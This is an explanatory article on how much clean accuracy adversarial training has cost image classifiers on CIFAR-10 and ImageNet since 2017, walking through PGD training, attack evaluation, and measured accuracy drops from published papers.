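# How much clean accuracy adversarial training has cost on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet since 2017

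## What the clean-accuracy drop is and how it is measured

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not alter its answer. It is the most widely studied defence against such changes for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The resulting network is usually less accurate on unaltered pictures than a network trained without the defence, and the clean-accuracy drop is the difference between the two accuracies. Researchers have measured it since 2017, mostly on two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

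### Perturbations and the budget ε

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a score for every class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which that answer matches the label.

A network with high clean accuracy can still misclassify images that are almost identical to ones it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class. They got AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, to classify a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches without visibly altering them. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network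 was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but much fainter adversarial changes brought its accuracy to zero.

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is the change an attacker adds to an image x. To compare defences, researchers must limit the size of δ. They usually cap its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value, at ε: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The attacker may alter every pixel, but may not change any colour value by more than ε. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated 1/255 of the full range as the smallest difference the format records. A perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight such steps, about 3% of the range.

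Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can matter. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the budget ε stays the same for larger images.

### The two datasets

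CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the standard split of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class.

In this literature, "ImageNet" means ImageNet-1k, the part of a much larger collection that was used for an annual recognition contest. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Researchers report accuracy on the validation images because the organizers withheld the labels of the contest's test images. The task is harder than CIFAR-10 (120 of the classes are dog breeds), so undefended models are less accurate on it.

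The customary budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The weighted-sum argument gives one reason for a smaller budget on larger images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while an ImageNet image cropped to the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, or 49 times as many. If the average weight stayed the same, an attacker with half the budget could still shift the sum about 24 times as far. This is only a rough guide, because the size of trained weights may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took both thresholds from earlier papers, which had chosen values too small to change what an image shows. Accuracy drops measured at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet therefore correspond to different amounts of protection.

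### Adversarial training and PGD

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere within the budget:

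$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of labelled images and 𝔼 is the average over it. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

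The formula also gives a reason to expect lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training has to put a whole box of images around each training image on the correct side of the boundary between classes, whereas ordinary training has to do this only for the image itself. Mądry and colleagues argue that this requires a more complicated boundary, which a network needs more capacity to represent.

Exact solutions of the inner problem are out of reach for networks of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works on one image at a time:

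1. Start from a random point inside the box of allowed images around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, which tells for each value whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range (the "projection").
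5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each pass is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the random start moves a colour value from 100 to 103 and the gradient is positive for the next three steps, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

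The training program then updates the weights using the perturbed image and its original label. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the outer objective. Neural networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for each weight update, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

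A faster attack takes a single step of size ε. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method and trained networks on the examples it produced. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was larger, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow set of one-step examples and had no resistance to PGD.

### The drop, in points and as a ratio

The clean-accuracy drop is a subtraction:

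drop = clean accuracy of the undefended baseline − clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network

The drop is the clean accuracy of an undefended network minus that of the adversarially trained one, in percentage points. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, subtracts in the opposite order, so a loss is negative. Bunzel also observes that robustness papers nearly always report the clean and robust accuracy of their own network but omit the accuracy of the undefended one. Readers who want to calculate the drop therefore have to find a baseline themselves, and their choice can change the result by several points.

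The same drop can also be read as a ratio of error rates. The figures below are invented.

| Undefended clean accuracy | Adversarially trained | Drop | Error rate before and after | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 10 points | 5%, 15% | 3.0 |
| 76% | 66% | 10 points | 24%, 34% | 1.4 |

A ten-point drop in clean accuracy triples the errors of a network that starts at 95% and adds about two fifths to those of a network that starts at 76%. In general, the drop multiplies errors by 1 + drop/(1 − a), where a is the undefended accuracy and both are written as fractions. This factor rises steeply as a nears 100%, so the same ten-point drop from 99% would mean eleven times as many errors. The 76% network would have to fall to 28% for its errors to triple.

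Both readings are correct. The drop in points is the number of extra mistakes per hundred images, which is useful to someone running the classifier on a known number of images. The ratio measures how much less reliable the network is than the undefended one. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks reach about 95% accuracy and the older ImageNet ones about 76%, so the same drop in points is a much larger relative increase in errors on CIFAR-10.

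### Sampling error

An accuracy a measured on n test images has a standard error of √(a(1−a)/n). For 94% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points. For 67% on 1,000 images, it is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points, so the true accuracy could easily be between 64% and 70%.

Attacks on ImageNet networks are slow, so evaluators often run them on a subset of the validation images. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used 1,000 images, and Croce and colleagues later settled on a fixed 5,000. At 67% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 points with 5,000 images and would be 0.2 with all 50,000.

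A drop is the difference between two such estimates. For the invented pair at 95% and 85% on 10,000 images, treating the two errors as independent gives a standard error of about 0.42 points. In practice, both networks are tested on the same images and tend to get the same hard ones wrong, which makes the standard error smaller. If only the undefended network is right on 1,200 images and only the robust network is right on 200, the net drop is still ten points, but its standard error is about 0.36 points. Calculating this requires image-by-image results, not just the two published percentages.

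The formula leaves out some sources of variation. Croce and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network changed by up to 0.16 points when they used different versions of the software libraries that load and resize images. Retraining a network from a different random initialization also changes its accuracy. Differences of a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10 therefore deserve little weight, and even a two-point difference on a 1,000-image ImageNet subset may be noise.

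### Robust accuracy, AutoAttack and RobustBench

A drop in clean accuracy is hard to interpret without the robust accuracy gained in return. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators attack the network and measure the share of images it still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy because an attack may miss a perturbation that works, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

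PGD itself can be weak in this sense. Croce and Hein traced this weakness partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 network, they divided all the class scores by a constant, which does not change its predictions, and PGD began to succeed where it had failed.

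AutoAttack runs four attacks whose settings don't need tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by the overall scale of the network's output scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the output scores instead of gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

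Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with no random component. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 the difference exceeded ten points. This matters for measuring the clean-accuracy drop because the networks that had seemed to combine robustness with high clean accuracy did worst. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, nine had clean accuracy above 89%, and eight of those had robust accuracy more than 15 points below the reported figure. One with 93.52% clean accuracy fell from a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% to zero. The ninth, which was trained with extra data, lost only three points.

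RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. For each network it lists clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and, where a stronger attack exists, the lowest known robust accuracy. It also names the architecture and notes whether training used extra data. Croce and colleagues set it up and run the evaluations themselves instead of copying figures from papers. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks with random components and networks that solve an optimization problem for each input, because all three tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

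By April 2026 the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 99 rows. The last row is its only undefended network, a WideResNet-28-10 (a network with shortcut connections between layers, 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width), with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top network has 93.68% clean accuracy, a drop of 1.1 points from the undefended network, and 73.71% robust accuracy. The network two rows from the bottom has 93.79% clean accuracy, a drop of 1.0 points, but only 0.26% robust accuracy. The top network is a far larger WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, so its 1.1-point drop combines the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the accuracy gained from a larger network and more data.

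## 2017–2018: the first measurements on CIFAR-10

Later work starts from the CIFAR-10 figures in the paper by Mądry and colleagues that introduced PGD training. They trained three versions of each of two networks, one on ordinary images, one on single-step (FGSM) examples and one on seven-step PGD examples. One table includes an undefended baseline for each network, so readers can calculate the drop in clean accuracy from it.

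### Two networks, three kinds of training

The smaller network, which the paper calls "simple", is a standard residual network for CIFAR-10. Its layers have between 16 and 64 filters, which are small pattern detectors. The "wide" network has ten times as many filters in all but the first group of layers. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to its number of filters times the number in the layer before it, so the wide network has roughly a hundred times as many weights.

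All perturbations had a budget of 8/255, and every accuracy below is for the full 10,000 test images.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Drop | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | ordinary images | 92.7% | – | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 5.3 | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4% | 13.3 | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary images | 95.2% | – | 32.7% | 3.5% |
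| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 4.9 | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 7.9 | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. The simple network gained about as much robustness, 43 points, but lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and the PGD-trained wide network reached 50.0% against seven-step PGD, the number of steps used in training.

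Training on FGSM examples lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 4.9 points and gave it no resistance to PGD. The network was more accurate on FGSM examples (95.1%) than on clean images (90.3%), although an attack normally lowers accuracy. It had overfitted to the one-step examples, an effect that Mądry and colleagues call "label leaking".

Under PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the simple one on clean images but only 2.1 points more accurate under attack. Under ordinary training, the wide network's lead on clean images was 2.5 points. Mądry and colleagues saw a more extreme effect of network size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where they started from a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits from ordinary images, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. The researchers argued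 that a network with too little capacity has to sacrifice clean accuracy to get any robustness.

Madry et al.'s full-sized MNIST network lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran on it directly. On CIFAR-10 they called the robustness "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it. They compared only two network sizes, so their data could not show how much further a wider network would reduce the drop in clean accuracy.

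### The released network

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, invited other researchers to attack a wide network trained in the same way. They published the code in July 2017 and kept the weights secret until December. Most later comparisons use this network. It has 87.14% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% in the paper, and 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8%, so it probably came from a separate training run. The difference in clean accuracy is about half a standard error, which is too small to be meaningful.

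Stronger attacks then slowly lowered the measured robust accuracy. In August 2018 one entrant, Tianhang Zheng, lowered it to 45.21% by restarting PGD from ten random points, and to 44.71% with a new attack. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% with AutoAttack in 2020. The total drop was three points in more than two years, which is small compared with the drops AutoAttack caused for many other defences.

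The 87.14% has not changed, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on any attack. The drop is 8.1 points measured against the 95.2% of the wide undefended network in the 2017 paper, and 7.6 points against the 94.78% of the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. (The leaderboard lists the released network as a WideResNet-34-10, in 79th place as of April 2026.) Both drops are close to the mean of 7.59 points that Bunzel calculated in 2026 by comparing 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture.

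### A small network, and batches that are half clean

Before 2018, there was a reasonable argument that adversarial training should raise clean accuracy. Adding altered copies of images, such as flipped or cropped ones, to a training set usually helps by increasing variety. Adversarial examples could be seen as the most useful altered copies because they are the hardest for the network to classify.

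In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. As they added images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. With the whole training set, clean accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget ε grew.

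Their CIFAR-10 network was a small residual network that reached 92.20% clean accuracy without a defence. Trained entirely on PGD examples at 8/255, it reached 79.57%, a drop of 12.6 points, and its robust accuracy went from zero to 41.93%. (At 2/255 the drop was only 2.6 points, with 69.92% robust accuracy at that smaller budget.)

One possible explanation for the drop is that the network trained only on perturbed images. An earlier study of adversarial training on ImageNet had recommended mixing in clean, unmodified ones, so Tsipras and colleagues trained the same network again with clean images as half of each batch, the group of images used for a single weight update.

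| Training at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Drop | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 92.20% | – | 0.00% |
| Half clean, half PGD | 84.72% | 7.5 | 37.56% |
| PGD examples only | 79.57% | 12.6 | 41.93% |

Including clean images in training raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. At 4/255 the tradeoff was slightly worse, with a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 2.2. The lack of clean images therefore explains part of the drop in clean accuracy, but adding them back mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. TRADES, a 2019 training method, added a setting to the loss function that controls this tradeoff.

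The half-clean network also shows that a drop in clean accuracy can be misleading on its own. It lost 7.5 points, slightly less than the 7.9 lost by the wide network from 2017, but it classified only 37.56% of attacked images correctly, compared with 45.8% for the wide network.

### Why the two papers measured 7.9 and 12.6 points

Both papers used the same budget, the same kind of attack in training and the same dataset, and they share two authors, Mądry and Tsipras. The drops differ because the networks do. The one in the 2018 paper has groups of 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters with five residual units each, which is the design of the simple network from 2017 and not of the wide one. The matching comparison is therefore with the simple network, and there the two papers nearly agree:

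| Network | Undefended | PGD-trained | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2017 | 92.7% | 79.4% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Small, 2018 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Wide, 2017 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |

The drops in the first two rows differ by 0.7 points, about what sampling error and a fresh random initialization could produce. The wide network of 2017 lost 4.7 fewer points of clean accuracy than the small network of 2018, because it started 3.0 points higher and finished 7.7 points higher after PGD training.

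Adversarial training multiplied the clean error rate by a similar factor, 2.6 to 2.8, in all three networks. The wide network lost fewer points because it started with a lower error rate. Three networks, two of them of the same design, are too few to establish a general rule. Even so, "7.9 points" and "12.6 points" are poor summaries of the accuracy lost to PGD training at 8/255 unless the undefended accuracy is given too.

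### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial classification problem for which they proved that better training could not remove the drop in clean accuracy.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

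The first feature, x₁, matches the label most of the time, say 95%. Each of the others comes from a normal distribution whose mean is a tiny distance η to the correct side of zero, so any single one is almost useless, but together they predict the label very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, for example, their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. To get high clean accuracy, a classifier should use the average and mostly ignore x₁.

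An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06, can move each weak feature toward the wrong label. This centres their average at −0.03y, so its sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of x₁, because that would take a change of 1 or more. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Some cleverer combination of the features might seem able to get both. The theorem rules that out. Against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

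$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

The factor of 19 comes from the inputs on which x₁ and the weak features point to different labels. These make up 5% of unmodified inputs, and on them the weak features are right because x₁ is the one that flipped. After the attacker reverses the weak features, they make up 95% of inputs, and x₁ is right. They have the same distribution in both situations, so no classifier can tell the two apart. A classifier that follows the weak features on some fraction of these inputs therefore gains that fraction of the 5% in clean accuracy and loses the same fraction of the 95%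 in robust accuracy, which is 19 points of robust accuracy lost for each point of clean accuracy gained.

The result holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, so it does not depend on a shortage of data. In a second theorem, Tsipras and colleagues analyzed the training of a linear classifier in the same setting. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimizing the adversarial loss gives 95% for both when p = 0.95. In this artificial setting, adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by a little over four points, and no change to the method can avoid the drop.

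The theorem covers only one distribution, and the size of the accuracy drop depends on the choice of p. If x₁ were always right, there would be no drop. The theorem doesn't show how to measure p or η for photographs, so it can't be used to predict 7.9 points, 12.6 points or any other figure for CIFAR-10. It also applies to classifiers of any size, but the measured drop was 5.4 points smaller for the wide network of 2017 than for the simple one. At least 5.4 points of the simple network's loss were therefore due to the network rather than the images.

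### What researchers concluded by 2018

By the end of 2018, researchers agreed that PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they explained the loss differently. The 2017 paper attributed it to limited network capacity, which suggests building bigger networks. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that it "may in fact be an inevitable consequence" of clean accuracy and robustness being different goals, because ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns that a robust network can't use. They also described a third possibility, from a 2018 analysis by Schmidt and others, in which robustness needs far more training images than ordinary accuracy does. In that analysis, enough data would remove the conflict.

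In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 undefended ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to fail under smaller perturbations. This seemed to support the idea that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Their fitted curve implies that the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a classifier shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy goes from 60% to 80%. But the classifiers had different architectures and ordinary training, so the correlation can't show what happens to a given network when it is trained to be robust.

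### Is CIFAR-10 like the artificial problem?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) gave the most direct reply to the theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, where they measured how far apart the classes of CIFAR-10 are in ℓ∞ distance. The closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, or about 54/255. The closest test and training images with different labels were 0.220 apart. Boxes of radius 8/255, the usual budget, can overlap only if the images at their centers are within 16/255 of each other, so no perturbation within that budget can turn a training or test image into a training image of another class.

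Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any perturbation of size r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. The artificial problem from 2018 lacks this separation, because its bell curves overlap and its first feature is noisy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

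This changes the argument less than it seems to, because the classifier in the proof needs every possible image of each class, and a training program has 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual images and that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect robust classifier might exist. They argued that networks might still rely on fragile features and would lose accuracy once training removed those features. The remaining question is whether a network can learn good enough robust features from the available images.

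More recent theory also suggests that the loss need not be large. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They proved that the robust classifier stays within a distance of order √ε, or of order ε in smoother cases, of the best possible ordinary classifier. The bound concerns the position of the decision boundaries and does not convert into percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

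The training runs in the 2020 paper show more about where accuracy is lost. The undefended network had 93.81% clean accuracy on test images and the PGD-trained one 83.51%, a drop of 10.3 points. On the training images the two were nearly equal, at 100% and 99.84%, so almost all of the drop appeared on new images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization. The PGD-trained network's clean test accuracy rose to 85.20%, while its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%.

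## 2018–2020: the first measurements on ImageNet

Adversarial training takes far more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has more than 25 times as many training images and each is much larger. The first researchers to try it on ImageNet therefore used single-step attacks, and they measured a drop in clean accuracy of less than one point. Multi-step training followed in 2018, and at commonly used perturbation budgets it usually lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points.

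### Single-step training of Inception networks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Google's Inception v3 network on batches in which half the images were adversarial. Their attack took one step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. For each image, they chose a random limit on the change to each pixel, up to 16/255, because networks trained with one fixed limit became robust only at that limit.

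They chose this attack over FGSM to avoid an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but more than 86% of images perturbed with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues later saw the same effect on CIFAR-10.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and under two attacks at 4/255, both aimed at the least likely class. The multi-step attack takes five steps, and its results come from slightly earlier versions of the two networks.

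| Inception v3 | Clean accuracy | Under single-step attack | Under multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.4% | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 77.6% | 74.0% | 7.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, and by 0.6 points for a slightly deeper network. The loss grew with the share of adversarial images in the batch. In a separate series of runs, clean accuracy was 78.2% with no adversarial images, 77.6% when they made up half the batch, and 76.3% when they made up all of it, a total drop of 1.9 points.

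Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training had raised clean accuracy on small datasets but not on ImageNet because it acts as a regularizer, a constraint that discourages memorization. ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their training images, so a further constraint lowered clean accuracy.

The small drop in clean accuracy came with almost no protection. Under the multi-step attack, the trained network classified 7.5% of images correctly, two points more than the undefended network. Under another multi-step attack, which raises the loss for the correct label, it did slightly worse than the undefended network, with 25.2% accuracy against 28.1%. The researchers also tried training on multi-step examples, but this gave no robustness, and they could not prevent a significant loss of clean accuracy.

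Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A single-step attack assumes that the loss changes roughly linearly around the image, so that the gradient at the image points toward a damaging perturbation. Training can lower the loss on single-step examples either by making the network stable or by bending the loss surface until that gradient no longer reliably points toward a damaging perturbation. In the second case, damaging perturbations remain, and a multi-step attack finds them because it recomputes the gradient as it moves. This also explains why clean accuracy hardly fell, since the network did not have to give up the fragile patterns that help it on ordinary images.

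### Feature denoising at 16/255

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to run multi-step PGD training on ImageNet, using Inception v3 and 53 parallel workers. Later that year, Xie, Wu and colleagues, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reported a much more robust network and the clean accuracy of its undefended counterpart.

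They trained ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, for 110 epochs (passes through the training set), using only adversarial images. Each attack took 30 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its full range. They also trained a version with four "denoising blocks", which are meant to suppress the spurious activity that adversarial perturbations produce in a network's intermediate outputs. Each block does this by averaging every location with others that have similar values.

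| Network | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Drop | Under 10-step PGD | Under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91% | 62.32% | 16.6 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 79.08% | 65.30% | 13.8 | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks added 3.0 points of clean accuracy under adversarial training and 0.2 under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 in 2017, extra width also raised clean accuracy more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. One architecture can therefore lose less clean accuracy from adversarial training than another, even if it is no more accurate under ordinary training.

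A budget of 16/255 is four times the one that later became customary, but the task was not correspondingly harder because the attacks were targeted. The attacker picked a wrong class at random and pushed the image toward it. With 1,000 classes, a random one is often very unlike the true class, so the attacker might have to turn a goldfinch into a space heater. Most later ImageNet work uses untargeted attacks, where the attacker can aim for whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, such as another small bird.

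### Two cheaper methods at 2/255 and 4/255

The denoising networks needed 128 graphics processors. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained robust ImageNet networks on four. Ordinary PGD training computes one set of gradients to build the perturbation and another to update the weights. Their method gets both from a single pass:

1. Run the network on a batch of perturbed images and compute the gradients for the weights and for the pixels together.
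2. Use the first to update the weights and the second to update the perturbation.
3. Repeat on the same batch m times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" (2019) trained on each minibatch m times in a row and divided the number of epochs by m, so the total computation stayed close to that of ordinary training. The results below are for ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that became the usual test case on ImageNet, under untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

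| Repeats per batch (m) | Clean accuracy | Drop | Under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.04% | – | 0.04% |
| 2 | 71.21% | 4.8 | 36.25% |
| 4 | 64.45% | 11.6 | 43.40% |
| 6 | 60.64% | 15.4 | 41.89% |
| 8 | 58.12% | 17.9 | 40.00% |

Raising the number of repeats, m, from two to four lowered clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy. Going from four to eight lowered both, clean accuracy by 6.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.4. The likely cause is the repetition itself, since a network trained with m = 8 makes half as many passes through the data as one trained with m = 4. Shafahi and colleagues had also repeated batches in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, without perturbations, and clean accuracy fell sharply when m was large.

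At 4/255 and m = 4, clean accuracy was 60.21%, a drop of 15.8 points, and accuracy under 100-step PGD was 31.8%. The researchers trained the same network with conventional two-step PGD, which took about three and a half times as long. It did better on both measures, reaching 64.13% on clean images, a drop of 11.9 points, and 36.3% under attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the single-step attack that had failed in 2016, but started it from a random point, as PGD does, and used a step size of 1.25ε. They trained on ImageNet for 15 epochs, beginning with reduced-size images and ending with full-sized ones. They also reran the method of Shafahi and colleagues with m = 4, which they describe as 92 epochs scaled down to 23 passes over the data.

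| ResNet-50 | Budget | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| "Free" method, rerun | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| Single step, random start | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| "Free" method, rerun | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

The two methods gave nearly the same robustness, but the single-step networks were 3.5 and 5.0 points less accurate on clean images. Wong and colleagues published no undefended ImageNet accuracy, but their single-step network at 4/255 was 20.6 points below the 76.04% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for an undefended network. Much of that drop probably comes from the short training recipe. When Wong and colleagues applied the same speed-ups to the "free" method, its clean accuracy fell from 60.42% to about 50%.

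The random start helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to zero within a few epochs. A single step from the unmodified image changes nearly every colour value by exactly ε, so the network learns to resist changes of that size but remains vulnerable to smaller ones. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, single-step training from the unmodified image gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD, while training from a random start gave 85.32% and 44.01%.

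### One recipe across architectures and budgets

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues made the most systematic early measurements in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained dozens of ImageNet networks with different architectures and perturbation budgets to test whether robust networks are better starting points for other image tasks.

Every network, including the undefended ones (ε = 0), was trained from scratch for 90 epochs with batches of 512 images, the same optimizer settings and the same learning rate, which fell tenfold every 30 epochs. The robust networks differed only in training on PGD examples made in three steps of size 2ε/3. The undefended networks are therefore baselines with the same architecture, data and training settings, but they took less computation to train, because each robust update needs three extra gradients.

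The table gives clean accuracy, with the drop in points in brackets. WRN-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide.

| Network | ε = 0 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 66.13% (3.7) | 63.46% (6.3) | 59.63% (10.2) | 52.49% (17.3) | 42.11% (27.7) |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.73% (2.1) | 72.05% (3.8) | 69.10% (6.7) | 63.86% (11.9) | 54.53% (21.3) |
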